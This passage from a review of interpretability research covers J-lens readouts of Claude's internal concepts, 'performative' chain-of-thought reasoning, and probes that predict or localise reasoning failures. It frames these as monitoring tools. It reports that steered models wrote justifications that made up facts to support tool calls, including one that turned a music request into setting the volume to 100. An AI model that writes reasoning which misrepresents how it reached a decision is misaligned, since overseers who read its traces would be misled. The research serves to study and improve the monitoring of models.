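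The "spider" vector might already have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal worked earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number.

They also tested a direction found without the J-lens. For each unstated concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this mean-difference direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 questions.

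| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the direction had little influence on the answer except through the J-space. An ordinary probe projects activations onto the whole direction, so its reading could rise without any change in the part that the model was using to reason.

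The difference was even larger for reports, where the model had to think of something from a category and name it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. In these experiments, reportability was a much better sign that the model was using a concept than decodability was.

### What fails without the J-space

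For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a band of layers. They spared any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they would disrupt the model's reasoning rather than block its next word. Twelve of the 14 tasks fell into two groups:

| Scores barely changed, even with the widest band | Scores fell well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
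|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging grammar | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Two-step factual questions |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks were versions of the GSM8K maths problems. The model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

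The researchers conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible processing but not for automatic processing. They call processing flexible when the model passes an intermediate result to whatever operation the task requires, as when it uses the language of a passage to name an author or a currency.

The trivia result fits this account poorly. The paper lists one-step factual recall as automatic, and Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Yet performance fell sharply on open trivia and not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The model could choose among options or copy from a passage in all five unaffected tasks, but had to produce its own words in the seven impaired ones. J-lens vectors promote words, and the researchers spared only the likely next tokens, so the removal may have suppressed words that the model needed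 later in its answer. The swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they produced a specific different answer, not just a worse one.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at the right column, which requires tracking the line's length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties at every position didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65.

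Processing can therefore be automatic without being surface continuation. A model that spots a French sentence in a new Spanish passage is responding to a property that the text would keep if it were reworded, even if the model doesn't use the J-space to do so. An empty J-space readout therefore doesn't show that the model is repeating a familiar word sequence. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest provisionally defining "automatic" tasks as those that don't need it, but then their conclusion that automatic processing doesn't need the J-space would be true by definition.

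### Outside reviews and replications

Anthropic invited several outside commentaries, which appear in a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One is *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda found the swaps in multi-step questions compelling evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He considers the J-lens only an approximate way to read that memory. It will miss concepts that have no single-token name, and he expects some false positives.

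Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the factual questions. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a "capital city" direction and reach Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude, swapping France took effect at earlier layers than swapping Paris. But in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found some prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may be right in some cases.

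In a comment on Nanda's review, one reader reports using a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a words-only classifier scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This is one self-reported result on one task, but it leaves open whether the lens detects much more than the text alone reveals.

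Others have used the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small example, and *JLence* is an individual's reimplementation for four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models.

Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with the brain, which the swap results don't depend on. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, izaktait argues that a transformer has no workspace because later layers never send information back to earlier ones within a pass. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this difference. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Erik Hoel objects that they dropped most of global workspace theory's requirements except those that accompany reportability, and that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, are more favourable, describing the J-space as an analogue of the workspace.

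### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A concept can also be active when it is unrelated to the text. In 2025, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Lindsey computed a mean-difference direction for each word from the model's activations after a request to talk about that word, then measured how closely the residual stream matched this direction as the model wrote the sentence. The match was closer when the model had been told to think about the word than when it had been told not to.

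Gurnee and colleagues found a similar result with the J-lens. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" ranked first in the readout partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers. A monitor could correctly detect arithmetic in these activations, but it would be wrong to infer that the copied sentence depended on that arithmetic.

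A concept appeared in the activations less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to focus on it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. Mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. So a concept may be present in the activations just because its name is in the prompt.

A 2026 replication of Lindsey's experiment covered 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. When told to think about the word, every model represented it more strongly than unrelated words. When told not to, the models represented it about as strongly as unrelated words, though often slightly more. This difference showed no clear trend with model size.

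Even the smallest models showed the effect, so the replicators doubt that it requires a model to monitor its own thoughts. They suspect a simpler mechanism that Lindsey had also proposed, in which the instruction tags certain tokens as worth attending to and attention heads pick up the tag. They didn't examine the heads to test this. Gurnee and colleagues did find that the effect tended to grow with size among the Claude models, but they used a different measure, counting how often a concept reached the top of the J-lens readout.

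### Information in the input and in the answer

Where in the text researchers read the activations also matters. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared activations at the tokens of a text with those at the tokens of the model's answer. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on five tasks in which the model judges a text and answers yes or no. They put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. They then used probes to predict the correct judgement from each set of activations.

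Changing the prompt format shifted probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points at the input and 2.2 points at the answer. The stability at the input shows that the model encodes much of the information needed for the judgement while reading the text, even when the question comes afterwards.

This information was a poor guide to what the model then did. The researchers used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare probe results with behaviour. Across models, tasks and formats, it was −0.15 for the input and 0.62 for the answer. They also calculated it over individual examples within each task:

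| Task | What the model judges | Input | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWOK | Everyday plausibility | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| oLMpics | Consistent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| BLiMP | Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| ToM | Claims about events in a story | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Waldis and colleagues report a wider gap on knowledge and reasoning tasks than on tasks sensitive to surface form. EWOK and BLiMP fit this pattern well. But the gap on oLMpics is only slightly wider than on StereoSet, and the gap is smallest on ToM, a theory-of-mind task they group with reasoning.

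To test causation, the researchers blocked attention from the instruction to everything after it. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input and 3 at the answer. The probes could therefore still decode the information when the models had almost stopped giving correct answers. However, the models' accuracy with the instruction first had averaged about 66%, so a 58-point fall leaves it far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models had probably stopped answering yes or no at all, so the fall is weak evidence about whether they could still make the judgement. When the researchers blocked attention only from the instruction to the text, the models' accuracy fell by just 4 points.

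The correlation may also be stronger at the answer because, if the activations include those at a "yes" or "no" that the model has already written, a probe can detect the answer from the word itself. The researchers found that these probes agreed most with the model's behaviour in the early layers, where an activation contains little information beyond the current token. We would expect this if the probes were partly detecting the written answer.

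The stable input readings are compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a question changes what appears in the J-space while the model reads. They asked Sonnet 4.5 either to predict the next word of a passage or to say when its events took place. The word "past" appeared in the readout only when they asked about timing, even though the model's predictions used the right tense in both cases. A probe can recover a property that the model encodes regardless of the question, whereas the J-lens shows the property when the model is preparing to name it or reason with it.

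### A few tokens carry most of the signal

Waldis and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, which may have hidden some of the information at the input. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored each token separately, by the dot product of its activation with a concept's direction. On one image dataset, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens in regions labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues call these very high-scoring tokens SuperActivators.

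They explain the pattern with a simplified attention head that both looks for a concept and writes it back. If sᵢ is the concept score of token i, the head changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ = softmax(γ sᵢ sⱼ) add up to 1.

Suppose eight tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The low tokens attend equally to all ten and rise to 0.30. The middle token attends more to the high scorers and rises to 1.57. The top token attends to them even more and rises to 2.97. The gaps between the three scores have grown from 1 each to 1.27 and 1.39, so the top token's lead has increased. After many repetitions, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the relative differences among the highest scores fade. However, the proof suggests that real models usually have too few layers to reach that point.

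Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts by comparing a concept's highest token score in a text or image with a threshold. They measured performance with F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every true case without false alarms. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the F1 values on three text datasets were 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 using the highest score, and 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 using the average score. For most concepts, detection worked best when only 5% to 10% of scores from labelled tokens exceeded the threshold.

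Wang and colleagues, by contrast, improved their sparse autoencoders by averaging over longer passages. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues trained new features to describe a whole passage, while Goldberg and colleagues applied existing directions to concepts that may occupy only a few words. Sparse-autoencoder features were the one exception in the SuperActivator study, performing similarly whether the threshold included few or many tokens, perhaps because their training already encourages a few strong activations.

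A monitor should keep token-level scores as well as their average, though setting the threshold requires labelled examples. The benchmarks test only whether a text or image contains a concept, not whether the model uses it in an answer.

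## Can activations show that written reasoning is not changing the answer?

Reasoning models often keep writing after their answer has stopped changing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning trace performative when the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but writes as if it were still working it out. If activations showed when the answer had settled, a monitor could give less weight to the text after that point, or the model could be stopped there to save tokens. But continuing a familiar pattern is only one of several reasons a model can settle early.

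### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Both answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad test that relies mainly on recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. The researchers predicted each model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from progressively longer opening portions of its trace.

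Three methods estimate the model's answer from a partial reasoning trace. An attention probe takes the activations at all the tokens so far, weights them by learned importance, and gives a probability for each option. Forced answering ends the trace early and makes the model choose an option immediately. In the third method, which uses only the text, another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the partial trace and names the option the first model seems to have chosen, or replies that it can't tell yet.

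At its best layer, the attention probe predicted R1's final MMLU answers with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. A linear probe, which reads one token at a time, reached only 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, which is about chance. R1's answer apparently isn't readable at every token, so a monitor that projects each token onto a fixed direction would probably miss it for much of the trace.

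### The performativity rate

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. To summarise this difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes within each 5% of the trace. The performativity rate is the average difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's.

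Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 80% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. With position measured from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, so the rate is 0.5. The researchers found these rates:

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
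| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, and the probes were less accurate on GPQA. That lower accuracy doesn't explain the lower rates on GPQA, because forced answering, which needs no training, also gives lower rates there. But the difference between benchmarks is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU.

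The rate compares slopes, so it misses a constant gap. If the probe rose from 50% to 80% and the monitor from 20% to 50%, the rate would be 0 even though the probe was 30 points ahead throughout. R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore means that the text and the internal readings became informative at nearly the same pace, but the text could still have lagged behind.

The gap on MMLU also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. R1 presumably gets most MMLU questions right, so a capable model that answered them itself would predict many of R1's final answers without seeing the trace or the activations. The study doesn't include this baseline.

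Smaller models derived from R1 seemed to depend more on their traces. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU fell from 73% for the 32-billion-parameter version to 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, where accuracy started near chance. A model that has stored fewer facts may have to work out more of the answer as it writes.

### When the model changes course

A trace would be especially misleading if the model wrote "wait" or "actually" while its internal confidence stayed high. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in the traces. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU.

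R1 changed course 2.0 times per 100 steps in these confident traces and 4.5 times in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. So most changes of course probably occurred where the probe was less certain or its reading shifted. The claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong, because the confident traces still had about half as many per step as the others.

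Individual reconsiderations were harder to match to shifts in the probe's reading. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as in other stretches. This relationship didn't appear on GPQA, GPT-OSS showed different patterns, and the results changed with the number of steps considered. The word "wait" is some evidence that a model is uncertain about a question, but it doesn't reliably show when the model changes its answer.

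### First guesses

An early reading may reflect a guess that the model later revises. One MMLU question asks what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe on R1 first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. The difference between the two versions came up in the text at step 38, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A system that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the Python 2 answer.

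Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how often a model's answer changes by making it answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, averaged over their datasets. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, it never changed the answer it gave with no reasoning. After its last change of answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

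However, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed and then changed back within three steps about three times per trace. A single reading could fall during one of these brief changes, so Datta and colleagues also used a smoothed version, which counted a new answer only after it had lasted several steps.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) focused on cases where reasoning clearly helped by excluding questions the model could already answer correctly without it. In the remaining maths, logic and science problems, one sentence often took the model from no firm answer to its final one. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

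Before the boundary, some traces passed through one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the researchers sampled several traces for the same problem, many of the same wrong guesses reappeared, which suggests that they were not just noise from forcing an answer too soon.

Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on task difficulty. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues, by contrast, found a large difference between MMLU and GPQA. This may be because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that needed no reasoning, which are probably the ones that make MMLU traces look so performative.

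### Decisions before the first written step

A model's final answer can sometimes be predicted from its activations before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions and computed a mean-difference direction from activations at the last token of the prompt. This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

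Even when the answer can be read almost perfectly from activations before the written reasoning begins, that reasoning can still change it. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer flipped in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the correct answers on anachronisms flipped in every model. So the models could answer these questions without written reasoning but often followed it when it led to a different answer.

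Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar early signal for actions. Using the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, they trained linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Linear probes work here because they always read the same position, while those in *Reasoning Theater* had to work at any point in a long trace.

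The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way through the trace and recovered by the end. More than 80% of the early readings matched the final decision, but the prompt alone may reveal much of that decision. In BFCL, the researchers combined a set of requests that the available tools could handle with a set that they couldn't, and a classifier given only the words might have learned to tell the two sets apart. The study reports no such baseline.

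Its steering test provides stronger evidence. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction between the two decisions from the activations just before the trace, and steered the models both ways along it. At the strongest setting, the decision flipped in these percentages of 100 held-out examples:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
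| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated true-or-false direction produced no flips, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned that the user might want the song, then set the volume to 100.

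Such invented justifications were common. Two language models classified how the steered responses had changed, and they agreed on 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, they judged that the response had made up facts, values or intentions to support the call. A trace can therefore appear to explain a decision that steering caused.

But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so the result can't be attributed only to a decision made before the written reasoning began. Qwen was also easier to steer with reasoning than without it. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. We would expect similar rates if the written reasoning had no influence. The reasoning may have carried some of the steering's effect through to the final decision, but a longer response also gives steering more tokens to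 act on.

Cox and colleagues had the same difficulty because they steered at every generated token, including the answer. Their direction changed answers more often than random directions of equal length, but they had little success steering a reasoning model.

### Changing the text after the answer has settled

Editing the trace is a more direct way to test whether its later part matters. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the commitment boundary, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary.

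This comparison favours the later text. In the first condition the model could still read the intact derivation, while in the second the researchers removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not correct the altered numbers. Changing half of the later numbers also altered the answer in 28% of runs. The text after the boundary usually has little effect on the answer, but the model sometimes follows it.

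In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to check whether a model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 at each step. They compared this with whether the text had already stated that answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers recorded, the text continued while the probability hardly changed.

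They also report that the model's answer never changed during such steps, but this follows almost directly from how they defined the steps. In a more informative test, they replaced the steps with other text, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference well within chance.

The agreement score is less dependable. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. This swing could come from how the lens reads the answer token rather than from a difference in reasoning. Written reasoning also tended to help more when agreement was lower, so a trace can be useful even when it is a poor record of when the answer formed.

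### How much of the benefit comes from nearby words

Written reasoning might also help because of the words it contains, regardless of the argument they form. To test this, Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a complete rationale and then gave it to the same or another model to read before answering. They shuffled the rationale's sentences, its individual words, or blocks of three words whose internal order they kept. For one pairing of writer and reader, accuracy was:

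| What the reading model received | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled words | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Shuffled three-word blocks | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Shuffled sentences | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original rationale | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The shuffled words alone gave 57% of the full benefit on MMLU-Pro and 41% on the maths problems. Three-word blocks gave 83% and 75%. Sentence order hardly mattered in either case. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished rationale helps mainly through its vocabulary and combinations of nearby words.

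They also used multiple-choice questions to test simpler explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, so the reader wasn't just copying the conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. Activation patching traced most of the gain from three-word blocks to early to middle layers, where a token's representation can include information from the tokens immediately around it.

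This account covers how a model reads a finished rationale but not how a model writes one. A model writing a rationale may need each step to produce the next, and the text can contain the results of those steps. For example, "x = 4" fits in a three-word block, and a model reading it could use it without following the derivation. So a rationale could help the model that reads it through local word combinations even if conceptual processing produced it.

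### A settled answer is not necessarily a superficial one

The timing of an answer doesn't show what kind of processing produced it. In Gurnee and colleagues' spider example, Claude worked out the number of legs internally. If it had then written three paragraphs about arthropods, those paragraphs would have been performative, but the answer would still have come from conceptual processing. The direction that Cox and colleagues found for anachronisms promoted words such as "impossible", which suggests that the early signal was a judgement about the sentence rather than a stored "yes" or "no".

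Conversely, surface continuation can look like genuine reasoning by these measures. Suppose someone changes the numbers in a familiar problem, but a model still recites the memorised solution. If it reaches its answer only in the last line, the probe, the forced answer and the text monitor would all become accurate at the same time. The performativity rate would be close to 0, even though the model had followed a template throughout.

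Later steps can also be useful without changing the answer. A person who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. Forced answering shows that the model could already give its answer, but not what it would have done if a check had found a mistake. Scalena and colleagues also caution that later text might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and their test measures neither effect.

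The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. It separates three possible sources of the benefit from reasoning: the content of the written steps, the model's internal states, and the extra computation from generating more tokens. Wang favours internal states as the default explanation, but treats a probe result as evidence only of timing unless an intervention confirms that the state affects the answer.

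By this standard, the attention probes show only when the final answer becomes predictable. The steering results are stronger evidence, but they don't distinguish the effect of an early decision from the effect of steering applied later. Wang recommends experiments that change the meaning of a written step while keeping the amount of computation fixed, then compare the effect with that of a matched change to the internal states. If only the internal change altered the answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the written step was not contributing.

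### Stopping early

Stopping early to save tokens requires less evidence, because the answer only needs to have settled, for whatever reason. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports that stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. The results section reports savings of 68% on MMLU with a confidence threshold of 95%, and 50% on GPQA with a threshold of 80%. Both settings kept 97% of R1's original accuracy. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy.

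Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise whether the model had no firm answer, a temporary guess or its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final" reading kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such readings in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probes did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, but that baseline is easy to beat. Comparing them with a rule that stops once the text has stated the same answer several times would be a harder test of whether activations are needed.

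The accuracy lost by stopping early also varies by task. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same MATH-500 probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. For Qwen3-14B, the probe fired before the boundary in up to 21% of traces on benchmarks outside its training data. These probes predict whether an answer will last, not whether a reasoning step is correct. A reading that the answer has settled is therefore no reason to retry, because a model can settle early on a right answer as well as a wrong one.

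## Can a probe find the reasoning step that went wrong?

Detecting that an answer is wrong isn't enough to guide a retry, because it doesn't show whether another attempt could succeed or how much of the reasoning the model should keep.

In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) studied 1,423 problems that small reasoning models had failed at least once. Sampling again was enough to solve 43% of them. For another 37%, a different intervention worked better, such as mixing the model's token scores with those of an earlier version of itself. Nothing they tried solved the remaining 20%.

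The text often doesn't show where to restart either. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, used algebra software to check the equations that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, wrote while solving GSM8K problems. About 67% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day and their owner eats three. The model multiplied 16 by 3 instead of subtracting, but made no arithmetic mistakes in the rest of its solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that even when an inconsistency is visible, the mistake may have begun several steps earlier.

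A retry can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose retrying corrects a fraction R of the wrong answers and makes a fraction D of the right ones wrong. If a fraction π of the flagged answers are wrong, the average gain in correct answers per retry is πR − (1 − π)D, which is positive only when π > D/(R + D). With R = 0.1 and D = 0.2, more than two-thirds of the flagged answers would have to be wrong. Hegde measured a repair rate of 12.3%, so even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 correct answers from 540 retries.

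### Capability gaps, lost traces and near misses

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations can show which failures are recoverable and where the others went wrong. They sampled 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard maths problems. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger model's ended in a wrong answer.

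The researchers divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. They cut off the wrong traces at various steps and had the model finish them 8 or 16 times from each point. The share of these rollouts that reach the right answer is an estimate of V_t, the chance of success after step t.

A low V_t doesn't prove that a trace is beyond recovery, because the model may notice its mistake later. The researchers therefore also calculated the best reachable value:

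V*_t = max V_t′, for all t′ ≥ t

This is the highest chance of success at step t or any later step of the same trace. The failing step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Its position determines the kind of failure:

- In a capability gap, V* is already 0.1 or less at step 0, before the model has written anything.
- In a lost trace, which the paper calls a PIT, V* starts above 0.1 and falls to that level or below partway through.
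- In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end of the reasoning, although the model then gave a wrong answer.

Here is an invented trace with eight rollouts from each tested point:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated V_t | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| V*_t | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

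The failing step is step 8. No rollout succeeded after step 4, but two did after step 6, so the trace was still recoverable at that point. The reasoning could have gone wrong at step 7, since the procedure tests only every second step after step 2. The trace would be a near miss if three rollouts had succeeded after step 10, or a capability gap if none had succeeded from any point.

A simpler rule, choosing the first step with the lowest success rate, would have given step 4. On the real lost traces, this rule agreed with the researchers' definition only 15% of the time for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

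Capability gaps made up 56% of the smaller model's wrong traces and 53% of the larger model's. Lost traces made up 39% and 38%, and near misses about 5% and 9%. More than half of all retries would therefore have gone to problems the model almost never solved. A near miss might need only a new ending, while a lost trace needs a restart from before the failing step. The chance of success was usually already low just before that step, so the best restart point may be earlier.

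### What a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a small transformer as a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. The probe read activations from layers 23 and 24 at one token per step. They compared it with a baseline that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often sentences checked or revised earlier work.

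On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text baseline had 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided beforehand that a probe must beat its baseline by 0.05 to count as using information from the activations, and this probe did not. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations did add some information.

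In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage. After only the first reasoning step, their probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used word frequencies. The interval for the probe's AUROC is wide, from 0.63 to 0.84, and a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

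Subhnil and colleagues' probe also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. They counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Share of wrong traces missed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 72% | 80% |
| Lost traces | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses | 49% | 47% |

These rates are high partly because more than 80% of traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe gives most traces a high score. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct answers. The difference between lost traces and near misses is harder to explain by the share of correct traces. Perhaps the model has settled on a wrong approach in a lost trace, while its activations in a near miss still reflect some uncertainty.

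Much of that difference was related to simpler properties, though. When the researchers controlled for the initial chance of success, trace length, answer position and problem difficulty, the gap in miss rates shrank from 35 to 12.5 percentage points at 8B and from 22 to 3.7 at 4B. Only the 8B gap exceeded 8 points, the minimum they had set in advance for a difference worth counting. They didn't measure which kinds of failure the text baseline missed, so the pattern may not be specific to activations.

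A probe trained on different labels gave the opposite ordering. Subhnil and colleagues trained it on the same activations as the original, but for wrong traces they replaced the final label with the rollouts' success rates. At 8B, the original probe gave a lost trace a higher score than a near miss 76% of the time, while the new one did so 40% of the time. At 4B, the figures were 67% and 36%.

The new ordering follows largely from the training labels, since a near miss by definition has a higher rollout success rate at the end than a lost trace. The labels may not explain the whole reversal, because the new probe also had access to later steps when scoring an earlier one, weighted steps differently, and followed a different training schedule. Either way, a higher score for one kind of failure doesn't show that the model itself ranks them that way.

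### Separating capability gaps with transcoder features

The correctness probe missed capability gaps and lost traces about equally often, so Subhnil and colleagues tried to tell the two apart with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a few active features to predict a multi-layer perceptron layer's output from that layer's input, rather than to reconstruct the input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes as well as what information is present.

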